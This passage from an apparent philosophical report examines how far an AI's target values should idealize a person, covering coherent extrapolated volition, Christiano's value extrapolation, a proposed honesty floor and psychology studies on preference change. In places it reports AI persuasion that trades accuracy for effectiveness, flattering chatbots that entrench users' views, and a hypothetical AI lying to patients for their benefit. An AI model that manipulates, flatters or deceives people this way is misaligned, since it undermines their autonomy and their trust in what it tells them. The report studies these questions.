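Yudkowsky instead allows an off switch. Before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion, a tolerant and broad-minded "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Yudkowsky isn't sure that the finished theory would need a judge, but he is sure that the judge must not edit the outcome. An abolitionist of 1800 who was shown America in 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended and still be disgusted by interracial marriage. Yudkowsky argues that any future much better than the present will likewise contain something that horrifies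 us, so a judge who could edit it would remove some of the improvements. If the judge says no, the programmers may try again with a different design, but Yudkowsky suggests a limit of about three tries, because people who kept trying until they liked the answer would be choosing it themselves.

The Last Judge is an actual person who decides whether an idealized one has authority, the role Rosati assigns to the calm and sober self. But the calm self judges only her own good, while the Last Judge gives a single yes or no to the whole outcome on behalf of several billion people. If the judge approves of everything except what happens to Mara's congregation, Mara cannot object.

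### Two later versions

Yudkowsky later rewrote the proposal for Arbital, an online reference work. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Growing up together is no longer a separate condition, and the wish to be a better person has mostly become a matter of self-knowledge. In one example, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of all his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change his mind.

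This is a smaller intervention than reducing Fred's hatred, since the man only learns a fact about himself. But Arbital acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others. If Mara had perfect self-control, her faith might suppress her doubts, or her love of truth might overrule her loyalty. Arbital's companion page, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, adds that the extra arguments a person considers must not be "hacking my brain". The altruist and the egoist she would become disagree about which arguments do that.

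Where people's extrapolated wishes disagree, the AI in the Arbital version leaves them alone. It would protect everyone from being turned into paperclips but would not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. If the extrapolated wishes had nothing in common, Yudkowsky would suspect that the designers had chosen a silly way of extrapolating. He suggests similar restraint when one person's preferences are inconsistent. If someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, the AI could offer her all three at once and see which she takes, or explain the circle to her and ask what she would like it to do. If her answer depended on how the AI explained the circle, it could let her choose her own pizza and only make sure that nobody had poisoned it. Unlike the organiser who settled the traveller's preferences between cities, this AI can help her without first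 making her preferences consistent.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a correction about Bostrom's parliament, which he had recommended as a way to combine voices. In the original version, delegates bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate will become dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this favours anyone who sincerely wants to hurt the others. Suppose 1% of the delegates would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the rest, the random draw is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would be better off giving up the whole future in exchange for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, perhaps including himself, wasn't reliable enough to implement CEV.

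His other account of idealization is more mechanical. Suppose a person is about to drink a glass of bleach that she takes for water. An AI that has watched her for long enough will have an accurate model of how she makes decisions, and the model will correctly predict that she drinks the bleach. If the AI can separate the model into what she ultimately values and what she believes about the world, it can keep the first part and replace the second:

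what she will do = decision(her values, her beliefs)

what the AI should help her do = decision(her values, the AI's beliefs)

The AI knows what is in the glass, so the second line gives water. Yudkowsky would then extend the model by running it for longer, giving it accurate knowledge of itself, and perhaps offering it some choices about how to change.

In the basic step, the AI replaces some of the modelled woman's beliefs without simulating her learning anything. She never hears the news about the bleach, broods on it, or meets eloquent friends. This avoids several earlier difficulties. Gibbard's diner lost his appetite for company by keeping true facts vividly in mind, and Velleman worried about the order and wording in which a person hears the facts. Neither problem arises if the AI only swaps one set of beliefs for another, because the woman doesn't dwell on the facts or hear them in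 any particular order or wording.

But the substitution works only if beliefs can be separated from values. Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of a human being would be very messy, and that getting consistent values out of it is not as simple as editing the model or running it forward in time. Mara's wish to obey God, for example, looks like a value, but it refers to something she believes exists. If the AI's picture of the world contains no God, the substitution leaves her wish without an object, and the AI must decide whether she "really" wanted to be grateful, to be good, or to belong somewhere. She might accept one of those descriptions, but the substitution doesn't supply it.

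### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano, an AI researcher, tried to specify a goal of this kind in 2012. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew it was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and not obviously bring about something terrible.

The person in his proposal is a particular human being, whom researchers record in detail, for instance by neuroimaging. The definition then refers to H, the simplest mathematical model that fits the recording. Finding H by brute force would take more computation than anyone will ever have, but the definition can refer to H without anyone finding it, just as a mathematician can refer to the trillionth digit of pi without calculating it.

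Next, the definition places H in a simulated environment, T, which contains a computer of unlimited power, and lets H deliberate there for a very long time. At the end H produces a number, U. The AI's whole goal is to make U as large as it can:

U = the number that H outputs after deliberating in T

The AI can influence U, even though a definition has already fixed its value, because H can use the unlimited computer to simulate the AI and its world, see how the AI behaves, and choose U accordingly. U is then a grade for the AI's conduct, given by a person who has had as long as necessary to decide what deserves a high one. If H decides that the best thing the AI can do is replace itself with a different sort of system, H can reward that. In effect, H chooses a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and the AI tries to earn a high score.

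The AI doesn't have to run any of this. In an online discussion of the proposal, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano argues that we can already make good guesses about U. We suspect, for example, that H would give a low mark for torturing people, and an AI that reasons as well as we do could reach the same conclusion. Another participant replied with a case in which the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain recording, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover the original. An unlimited search would still recover it, so the definition picks out the same H and the same U. But the AI could no longer tell from the definition alone that H was a human being, let alone what H thought of torture. A correct definition can therefore give the AI no guidance, and the AI's good behaviour depends on what it can learn about H from elsewhere.

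Yudkowsky's clauses change a person's knowledge, speed of thought and motives. Christiano gives his person, H, time, safety and a computer, without directly adding to H's knowledge. H may study history, ask the computer for proofs, or build a wiser successor and hand over the decision. The designer doesn't have to say what counts as wisdom or which desires are shameful. A commenter on a later proposal, in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, liked Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of ethics.

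The same comment raises a worry that applies to every design here. People's moral views may depend heavily on the status games they are playing, and some of those games make people want to protect their views from further reflection. The man with the thirty-year feud is an example. Christiano's H could also do this, and could use an unlimited computer to do it.

Even when a proposal leaves values to the person, the setting can still affect that person. One participant in the 2012 discussion imagined being locked in a box for a hundred years to answer one moral question, growing resentful, and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by building an extremely pleasant place to work, then a community of colleagues. The colleagues might be copies of H, copies of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations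 of worlds like Earth.

That answers the complaint about boredom, but it makes the early decisions very important. Another participant thought inventing one's surroundings from nothing might change a person as much as an untested psychedelic drug. H might create an attractive companion and move on to a life of pure pleasure without answering the question. Someone else argued that a single person couldn't build a productive society of simulated minds and also keep everyone's values, including H's own, from drifting. Christiano himself pointed out a subtler change. H would soon notice the infinitely powerful computer and infer that the situation was hypothetical. Christiano thought that if he discovered he was in a hypothetical situation, his views on the moral importance of people in such situations would change.

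So the result depends on who H is. The first commenter, though enthusiastic, said that a village fool would fail and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would do better. If Mara were H, she might spend the first thousand years in a simulated convent or university, and the specification doesn't favour either. Earlier, Mara had to fill in the conditions S before her idealized self existed. Christiano's proposal lets that self fill in most of them, starting from Mara as the researchers recorded her, perhaps on an unusual day.

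Christiano's later essay *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world more loosely, as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. This version drops the recording and the simulation, along with the precision they were meant to provide.

### Informed preferences, thick values and a fixed floor

Some proposals idealize the person less. In a 2020 paper on AI and values, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things an AI might be aligned with, including a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, and her informed preferences. An AI aligned with her informed preferences does what she would want it to do if she were rational and informed. This is a simple full-information account. It idealizes her beliefs and reasoning, but does not require her to become kinder or grow up with the rest of humanity.

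Using informed preferences as the target would probably work well for Mara's everyday letters and savings, since most questions there resemble the one about the treasurer. It has the usual problem of deciding how much information to include. It also leaves out other people's interests, and a rational and well-informed man may still want to ruin his neighbour. Gabriel instead favoured principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, so reflection in his account is a way to find terms many people can accept rather than to discover one person's good.

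Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues went further in 2024 and questioned whether preferences, informed or not, are the right thing to work with. They argue that preferences leave out the "thick" content of human values. A thick concept, such as cruelty or generosity, describes and evaluates at once. A record of Mara's preferences would show that she ranks giving a tenth above giving nothing, but it wouldn't show that she gives out of gratitude, which she would need to know in order to decide what to do if the congregation closed. They also argue that some values may not be comparable on one scale. If they are right, this is trouble for Christiano, whose H must finish by producing a single number. (*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a personal blog post, makes a related complaint that Christiano assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and suggests that the choice fits ethics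 to the machine, since consequentialism is the easiest framework to teach to an optimizer.)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI follow standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. Joe Edelman and others have since argued for "thick models of value", which would represent values in a structured form so that a system could distinguish an enduring commitment from a passing wish. Such a model might help an AI manage Mara's affairs without imagining an improved Mara, because her reasons already contain much of what it needs. It would help less with working out what she would care about if her reasons turned out to be mistaken.

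Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, raise a different objection to preferences, that many of them are bad. They cite surveys in which roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting jobs through personal connections is common, and fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe is never justifiable. An AI that adapted to such norms would help sustain them. Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed floor instead. An AI should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the person's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, it may adapt to whatever values people have.

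The surveys measure people's actual preferences, which Yudkowsky also refuses to follow. Many people who tolerate bribery would presumably stop if they knew more and could change the system together, so Kazeev and Phan make a separate argument against CEV. They observe that CEV already requires accuracy and competence, since nobody can work out what a person would want if she knew more without getting the facts right, but it doesn't require honesty or lawfulness. People often do better with flattering illusions about their abilities and prospects, and an idealized humanity might approve of an AI that lied to patients so that they kept taking their medicine. A CEV system that reached this conclusion would lie, while an AI with the floor would not, whatever anyone's idealized self wanted.

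They defend the floor as a means to people's ends, not as an end in itself. Accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help almost anyone achieve almost anything, much as Rawls thought people would want certain basic goods whatever else they wanted. This supports a strong presumption in favour of honesty, but it supports an absolute rule less well, because the dispute is about cases where a lie would help. Kazeev and Phan answer that a system which weighed honesty against good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. That seems a good reason to distrust a machine's judgement about when to lie, but it applies to the machines we can build now. Yudkowsky could accept it for the present and still expect a wiser humanity to lift the rule.

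Kazeev and Phan also rely on idealization more than their argument suggests. They describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, and they recommend research on systems that learn "what humans would prefer given accurate information about consequences". They imagine an informed and reflective person but don't extrapolate her very far, and they fix in advance a few things that she may not revise.

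If Mara's AI had such a floor, it would have to tell her about the treasurer, even if her idealized self would rather spare her the news. It also could not invent a story to draw her away from the congregation or a miracle to keep her there. Kazeev and Phan would leave her to decide whether it should keep paying the tithe, which they consider a legitimate trade-off between values.

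## Evidence on whether people own the views they form when better informed

Norlin thought it was an empirical question whether ordinary people are like his chocolate-hater, who has no reason to care what an imaginary self would order. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle this, because nobody can give a person full information. The most intensive study described below gave people information over one long weekend. But psychologists and political scientists have tested some smaller claims that the philosophers rely on.

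### Which changes replace a person

Psychologists have tried to find out which changes would, in Noggle's terms, reach the core of a self, though they have usually asked people about changes to someone else. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. Each person read one of five versions of how the operation affected his mind, then rated the statement that the recipient is still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

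The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind came through unchanged and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Losing the memories of his own life raised it to 3.7, and so did losing his desires. Losing his moral conscience raised it to 4.8, the only average on the side of denying that he was still Jim.

In a second experiment, 209 Americans imagined pills that each permanently remove one trait, and rated how different the person would be afterwards, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, other personality traits 52%, and desires, memories and perception about 40% each. Religious piety, which the researchers' coders classed as a moral trait, scored 52%, so the average participant would probably say that Mara was about half different after a pill removed her piety.

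The list of moral traits included vices, and removing a tendency to be a jerk scored 64%, the same as removing empathy for people who suffer. *Investigating the Moral Self* also reports that moral change, for better or worse, disrupts identity more than memory loss does. The preference for morality over other traits was weaker or absent in people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy. In *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, Feldman and Wong (2025) report replicating the original findings and add comparisons with ideology and religion.

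These results support a premise that Rosati and Noggle share, that changing what a person cares about comes closer to replacing her than correcting what she knows does. They raise a problem for the clause in Yudkowsky's proposal that removes Fred's hatred, since most participants would presumably say that Fred without his hatred is a considerably different man. But they don't show that the kinder Fred lacks authority over the actual one, because participants rated how much the person would change, not whether he would welcome the change. Someone can want a pill because he thinks it would make him a different person, like the blunt man who is ashamed of being blunt.

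Participants may not even have been rating identity. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* reports that Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that this research confuses being the same person with being similar. A man can complain that his wife is not the woman he married while knowing that she is the same person. The paper tries to answer the objection by asking what we would owe to someone who had lost his morality or his memory, since we owe things to a particular person and not to whoever resembles him. That is a better question, but duties to a patient are still different from the authority of an advisor.

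### The observer's own values

People also distinguish changes that reveal who someone really was from changes that hide it. Newman, Bloom and Knobe found in 2014 that observers are more likely to attribute a change to a person's "true self" when the observers consider the change good. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the 2014 experiments with 803 Americans.

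In the first study, participants read about people whose behavior had changed. For each change, they said whether it came from the person's true self (the deepest and most essential part of them), from a surface self learned from others, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.7 of the four morally good changes to the true self, compared with 2.1 of the four bad changes and 1.5 of the four neutral ones. The effect was clear, though about half the size of the effect in the original study, which had only 130 participants.

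In the second experiment, half of the changes were conservative, such as an atheist becoming religious, and half were liberal, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each person had revealed a true self that had always been there. Liberals rated the liberal changes 6.1 and the conservative ones 4.9, while conservatives rated the liberal changes 5.6 and the conservative ones 6.6. This time the effect was much larger than in the original study. Newman and his colleagues had also told participants about a man who desires other men and believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to find his true self in the desire, and conservatives in the belief.

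Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, reports five further experiments in which people tended to believe that everyone has a true self deep inside that calls them to be virtuous. This belief affected what they thought a person valued and whether they thought he had shown weakness of will.

This is a problem for anyone who has to decide which changes bring out what a person really values. These experiments suggest that people could easily make the error Ben-Moshe warned doctors about. As Mara's faith faded, a programmer who thinks religion is a mistake would probably see her real self emerging, while her minister would see it disappearing, and neither would feel that he was imposing anything on her.

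Mara faces the same problem when she judges for herself. In a review of this research, Strohminger (2017) reports that people see the true self as good, whether it is their own or someone else's, and that this holds across cultures. So when Mara asks whether she would still really be herself after a change, her answer will probably depend on whether she approves of the change. Her sense of who she is may then give her little guidance beyond her present values.

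### Foreseeing one's own change

Rosati's test is whether a calm and sober person cares now what she would want under better conditions. Her answer means more if she has some idea how those conditions would change her. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue that people are bad at predicting how they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, most of them through the website of a popular television show. Some participants reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. They then compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds.

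At every age, people predicted they would change less over the next decade than people ten years older reported changing over the past decade. This held for personality (7,519 participants), the importance of ten basic values such as security and success (2,717), and preferences such as a favourite kind of music (7,130). For values and preferences, the gap shrank with age but remained among people over fifty.

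The older group might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed, where a higher figure means less change. The figure was 0.52 for the people actually measured twice, 0.51 when participants in the new study compared their present personality with the one they remembered, and 0.65 when they compared it with the one they predicted. So people seem to have remembered roughly how much they had changed but underestimated how much they would change. Faulty memory is also less of a concern in the preference study, since few people misremember who their best friend was.

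A critique in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that the researchers made no such check for values, which matter most to Mara. It also notes that someone who expects to become either more or less devout, but can't tell which, may sensibly put down no change as her best guess. Quoidbach and colleagues dealt with a version of this problem for personality by asking 1,163 people simply how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and the gap remained.

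A stronger challenge comes from research that followed the same people over time. Busseri and Harris (2020) describe their earlier finding, from a long-running survey of American adults, that most people either predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change in it. They trace the disagreement with Quoidbach's team to whether the direction of change is counted. Suppose a woman who rates her life 7 out of 10 expects to reach 8 and ends up at 5. It is correct to say that she expected too little change, because her rating moved two points instead of one, and also that she was too hopeful, because she expected to gain a point and lost two. Life satisfaction also differs from values, and someone could predict one well and the other badly.

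If the illusion does hold for values, Mara may imagine when she writes her specification that twenty years of reading and argument would leave her much the same but better informed. She may then approve a longer deliberation than she would accept if she knew how much it would change her, and her consent to the setting would be weaker evidence than it looks. The same finding can make her less afraid of change, since most people have already changed more than they would have predicted and seem content with who they are now. But their contentment is limited reassurance, because the man who had the brick operation is content too.

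People also misjudge how they would feel in a life they haven't led. Healthy people generally expect a serious illness or disability to make life much less happy than people living with it report. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues had kidney patients on dialysis and matched healthy people record their moods repeatedly during ordinary days. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, though healthy people predicted that they would be less happy on dialysis.

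Richard Lucas challenged that finding in 2007, using German and British surveys that had followed people from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations, depending partly on how severe the disability was, and recovered little. The two studies may not conflict, because someone can be in a good mood on most afternoons and still judge that her life has gone worse. Healthy people seem to overestimate a real loss.

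These studies bear on whether an advisor could learn what a life is like without living it. Tupa thought ordinary factual knowledge would be enough, but Sobel doubted it. The healthy participants knew roughly what dialysis involves, yet they poorly predicted how it would affect their mood. This favours Sobel, though their knowledge was far from complete. We can't simply take the patients' word either, because people who have adapted may judge by new standards, like L. A. Paul's vampires, and because Ines would also report that she is doing well.

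### A weekend in Dallas

Deliberative polls come closest to giving people better information and then asking for their views. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, bring them together to hear balanced arguments, and survey them again. In September 2019, America in One Room brought 523 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend. They discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in moderated groups of about thirteen, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. An advisory committee whose members held differing views had checked the briefing materials. A control group of 844 voters answered the same survey questions without attending.

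Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes on 26 of the 47 policy proposals, and by Sunday they had moved significantly closer together on 20 of them. Some shifts were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the harshest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group's views hardly changed.

The organisers combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from most liberal to most conservative. Ten months later, the participants' scores had moved most of the way back, and the long-term effect seemed to vanish when they were compared with the control group. But shortly before the election of November 2020, over a year after Dallas, the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by about 4 points, close to the real result, while the participants favoured him by 28. Participants were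 also following the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. The organisers call this a civic awakening. They found no sign that dropout from the later surveys explained the difference, though their account of how the weekend produced it depends on statistical assumptions they can't fully test.

A critic of idealization could say that the views people held on that Sunday weren't their own, because they went back to being themselves once the setting was gone. A defender could say that they forgot the arguments, and that forgetting a doctor's advice doesn't make it bad advice. The organisers' position is close to the defender's. They expect opinions to revert when people return to their usual friends and news, and they treat what the sample thought while the issues were fresh as a recommendation to the public. This is an epistemic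 use of the informed group, and it doesn't require the participants to keep the views they formed.

The votes complicate both readings because they suggest that something about the participants changed lastingly, even though their new opinions on particular policies mostly faded. Brandt's test of whether a desire survives the facts therefore has no single result here, since the answer depends on what we measure and when. The surveys recorded what people thought at each point, but not which opinions they regarded as really their own, so they don't directly test Rosati's claim about authority. They also concern public policy, and a person may find it easier to revise her view of a minimum wage than her view of God.

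Over the weekend, participants moved left on four of the topics and right on the economy, so the overall shift could have been different if the organisers had chosen other topics.

### Advice that starts from a person's values

In Dallas, people heard arguments from every side. An AI advisor might instead argue from what one particular person cares about, as Tubert's ideal advisor does. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such advice. They measured the values of 121 adults in the United States and Britain with a 21-item questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors.

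One dilemma is whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation at work. Suppose a participant's answers rank caring for others above achievement, which favours the party. One advisor recommends the party because being there shows care for the friend. Another also recommends it, but as a way to demonstrate competence and build a reputation. The third recommends staying home, because caring for a friend over the long run means not exhausting oneself. The third advisor's reasons match her values, but its decision does not.

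When asked which advisor they would consult about a similar choice, participants picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision in 40% of cases, the one that matched both their decision and their reasons in 31%, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. This is evidence against the idea that an advisor loses its standing with a person as soon as it disagrees with her. It also fits Beaulieu's reply to Rosati, which appealed to cares that a person already has. But shared reasons alone don't explain the choices, because when two advisors recommended the same decision, participants showed no clear preference for the one that gave their own kind of reasons.

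The researchers inferred each participant's "own" decision from the questionnaire rather than asking her what she would do. Some participants may have meant to stay home all along, in which case the third advisor was agreeing with them. Everyone also knew they were free to ignore the advice.

That freedom seems to matter. When participants imagined using the same advisors for new tasks, they no longer preferred the third advisor, and no advisor had a clear lead. They also turned down all three more often as the advisor's role grew, from 12% of choices about whom to consult to 27% about whom to let draft a message and 38% about whom to let act on their behalf. All the choices were hypothetical, and the fairest comparison is between consulting and acting, because those tasks involved the same situations while the drafting tasks involved different ones.

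Participants whose values gave them stronger preferences were more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting. The third with the strongest preferences chose no advisor in 41% of their choices about drafting, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. Mara would probably be among those with the strongest preferences. She might listen to a better-read version of herself argue from gratitude and loyalty and still not let that woman make decisions about her savings, and this evidence suggests that many people would not find that odd.

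### When the argument works anyway

If an advisor argues from Mara's values and she changes her mind, she may well say that she has seen something she had missed. Research on persuasion by AI gives some reason to doubt such reports. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel and two co-authors, in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on a moral dilemma and people's judgments shifted toward whichever side the advice favored. Like people persuaded by the brilliant orator who could have argued either side, the participants underestimated how much they had been influenced.

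Larger experiments suggest that more persuasive arguments can be less accurate. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on conversations between about 77,000 people and 19 language models on 707 political issues. Training and prompting the models to be persuasive made them considerably more effective, mainly because they put more information into their arguments, but it also made their claims less accurate. A listener who felt better informed after such a conversation would have heard more claims, but a larger share of them would have been false.

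An AI can also strengthen a person's view by agreeing with it. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied people who discussed personal conflicts with flattering chatbots. These people became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They owned their opinions more firmly even though they had not heard a better argument.

Several defenders of idealization need to infer that when a person accepts a new view after hearing reasons, the view is an improvement by her own lights. These studies weaken that inference. They also raise a problem for Ben-Moshe's recognizability condition, because a skilled enough persuader might lead Mr. R. to recognise the authority of almost any self. Philosophers could reply that an idealized person hears only truths, but they would still face Velleman's problem of how to present those truths, and Krügel's participants changed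 their judgments without needing to be told anything false.

A designer who could simulate Mara's twenty years might check for this by running them twice, once with a believer as her main companion and once with a sceptic. If each Mara came to agree with her companion, the result would mostly reflect the choice of companion. If both reached the same view, the designer would have better reason to think the arguments had persuaded her, though both companions might still share an assumption that the living Mara rejects.

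## How much idealization to impose

A designer could run Mara's twenty years twice, with different companions, to learn how much her conclusions in a particular setting depend on them. Someone would still have to decide what the setting should include, because her instruction, "do what I would conclude under conditions S", leaves S unspecified.

Most objections to idealized selves concern particular improvements. Galaxy Joe, for example, is a problem about enlarged minds, and the chameleon is a problem about living many lives. A designer can therefore consider the improvements one at a time. This report divides them into six, suggests limits for each, and then judges five rules. The scheme is the report's own synthesis of the arguments so far, and several philosophers would dispute parts of it.

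### Six improvements

Telling Mara facts is the easiest improvement to justify, because it removes mistakes about what her choices will do, such as the belief that her tithe reaches the congregation when the treasurer is pocketing it. But the designer has to choose which facts to tell her and in what words, and Velleman argued that the same information, worded differently, can leave a person wanting different things. Mara could limit the designer's influence by naming in advance the kinds of fact she wants her idealized self to know, such as where the money goes, whether the chapel roof is safe and whether anyone is lying to her. That covers the treasurer's false books and leaves out the altruist's novel unless she asks for it. However, like Dave, who never thought of a cat, she can't ask for a kind of fact that has never occurred to her.

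A person can also know a fact and give it no weight because she has never pictured it. Mara knows that part of her tithe heats a hostel in winter, but she has never spent a cold night there. Giving her a vivid sense of the hostel would correct that, but the designer could also steer her by making the hostel vivid and leaving the treasurer's new car as a line in a ledger. Sobel's ice cream tasting suggests treating every option alike, though nobody has a way to measure whether a hostel and a car are equally vivid. Gibbard's diner suggests waiting before asking, because most people who lose their appetite by thinking about digestion are soon hungry again. So the setting could make each option vivid and then give Mara a few weeks before asking what she wants. The length of the wait matters, since new opinions can fade, as they did after Dallas.

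Some errors about what a life is like persist however well it is described, as healthy people's guesses about life on dialysis suggest. Living the alternatives would correct them, but an advisor who has lived many lives is open to Sobel's doubts about her memory and Rosati's about her character. A designer can avoid both problems by having Mara talk to people who have lived the alternatives. She could spend an evening with a woman who left the faith at twenty and another with a woman who returned to it at fifty, and ask each what she misses. Like the vampires, these women would judge with converts' tastes, but Mara would know that and could allow for it. Remembering a life would teach her more, but it would also change the person doing the judging, which an evening's conversation is much less likely to do.

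Given time to think, Mara can notice that two of her convictions conflict or that her plan is needlessly clumsy. But other things can also happen to her in that time. Arbital makes this point about whole civilizations: an AI that asked what people would think in a thousand years might find that they had ruined their own brains while trying to improve them. Yudkowsky therefore wants to count changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. If Mara were widowed during her twenty years, the designer would have to decide whether the way grief changed her beliefs was a kind of understanding. With only a month or a year, he would face fewer such decisions, and her consent would mean more because she could better foresee the result.

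Greater mental capacity removes errors that come from being unable to hold everything in mind at once. Mara may not notice that two of the three hundred clauses in her pension contract cancel each other out. She would catch the problem with a larger memory, but a lawyer or a search tool could catch it without changing her. Such help can provide much of what theorists wanted from a bigger mind. It stops being useful when the answer depends on concepts she can't form, and then she can't check the advice any better than Joe could check galaxy Joe's. A cautious designer could speed up the kind of thinking Mara already does and refuse any enlargement of her mind whose results she couldn't follow.

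Editing a person's desires can correct failings that no amount of information can, such as the trapped climber's fear of the knife. It also leaves the most room for the designer's own values. Enoch would ask by what standard the designer picks the desires to remove, and the experiments on the "true self" suggest that he will tend to keep the ones he approves of. The narrowest permission would cover only edits that Mara had specifically requested while calm. She might, for example, ask that her fear of quarrelling with the treasurer be ignored. Even this permission would serve Ines badly, since she might ask to lose the small pang she feels when she walks past the evening school.

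The table sets out what four of the positions would allow.

| Improvement | Railton's advisor | Sobel's accurate picture | Noggle's core | Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | All of them | All that bear on what an option is like | Those that leave the core in place | Yes, with no set limit |
| Vivid acquaintance | Unlimited imagination | Yes, as complete as possible | Within the same limit as facts | The AI predicts feelings without sharing them |
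| Lived alternatives | Imagination replaces them | Desirable, but perhaps impossible | Not lives that need a different character | The AI predicts them and judges by present values |
| Time to think | No limit | Where it sharpens the picture | Enough to bring passing wants into line with deeper ones | Decades |
| Greater capacity | No limit | Where it sharpens the picture | Not if it would transform her | Yes |
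| Edited desires | None, though the advisor may recommend a change | Not justified by this argument | Outer desires only | Where she wishes to be different |

All four allow at least some facts, and they disagree most about larger minds and edited desires. Rosati would apply the same test to every row, allowing an improvement of any size provided that Mara, when calm, cares what she would want after it. Murphy would not improve Mara's desires at all, and would use facts only to work out how to satisfy them. Christiano would leave most of the rows to the person inside the simulation.

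### Five rules for accepting a verdict

Even a modest setting can produce a bad verdict, so a designer might add a rule about which verdicts the AI may act on.

He could ask the idealized self to advise the actual one. This deals with the conditional fallacy, since an idealized Mara who remembers every password can still tell Mara to write hers down. But if the idealized Mara has lost her faith, she might tell Mara to keep paying because those people are the centre of Mara's life, or she might equally tell her to stop wasting her money. Both are advice about Mara's actual situation, so the rule specifies whose circumstances the advisor considers but not whose values she judges by.

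Another rule would accept only verdicts that someone could explain to Mara's satisfaction. It excludes the mirrored machines, and it has the same purpose as Yudkowsky's measure of distance and Ben-Moshe's recognizability condition. The rule's effect depends on how long the explanation may take. If it has to be quick, the rule is rarely needed. Ben-Moshe observes that if Mr. R. could see immediately that he ought to accept treatment, his doctors would probably have no need to overrule him. Similarly, the AI could tell Mara about the treasurer and let her decide, so the rule would matter only when nobody could reach her. If the explanation may take years, it becomes the long course of argument that worried her. Either way, the outcome also depends on who explains. Training a system to find explanations that Mara accepts would train it to persuade her, with the loss of accuracy that Hackenburg's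 team found.

Railton hoped to reach A+ by many small changes, and a designer could turn that hope into a rule that each stage of Mara must endorse the next. Mara's weekly books already suggested that such a rule is too weak, and some arithmetic shows how weak. Suppose each step drops 5% of whatever remains of her original commitments, and each Mara approves because a twentieth seems a small price for what she learns. After n steps:

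share of original commitments left = 0.95ⁿ

One step leaves 95%, two leave about 90%, and fourteen approved steps leave about 49%, although no version of Mara ever agreed to lose half. If A endorses B and B endorses C, it doesn't follow that A would endorse C. The losses also affect later approvals. If the sixth step removes her habit of asking her minister before any large change, there is one fewer person to object to later steps.

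The remedy is to measure from the start. If Mara allows the process to drop no more than a fifth of her original commitments, it may take four of these steps, which leave 81%, but not a fifth, which would leave 77%. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit of this kind on AI systems that shape what people want. They compare a person's preferences under the AI's policy with those she would have under a baseline policy. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. Their constraint has two parts:

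distance from the baseline at every step ≤ δ

sum of those distances over the whole period ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but as written it limits how far the person has moved from the baseline at any moment, which is what the fourteen steps require. The sum also penalizes lasting changes, because a change that persists for ten steps counts ten times. However, the formula compares average preferences, so a policy with an even chance of making Mara a zealot or an atheist might leave the average unchanged and pass both tests.

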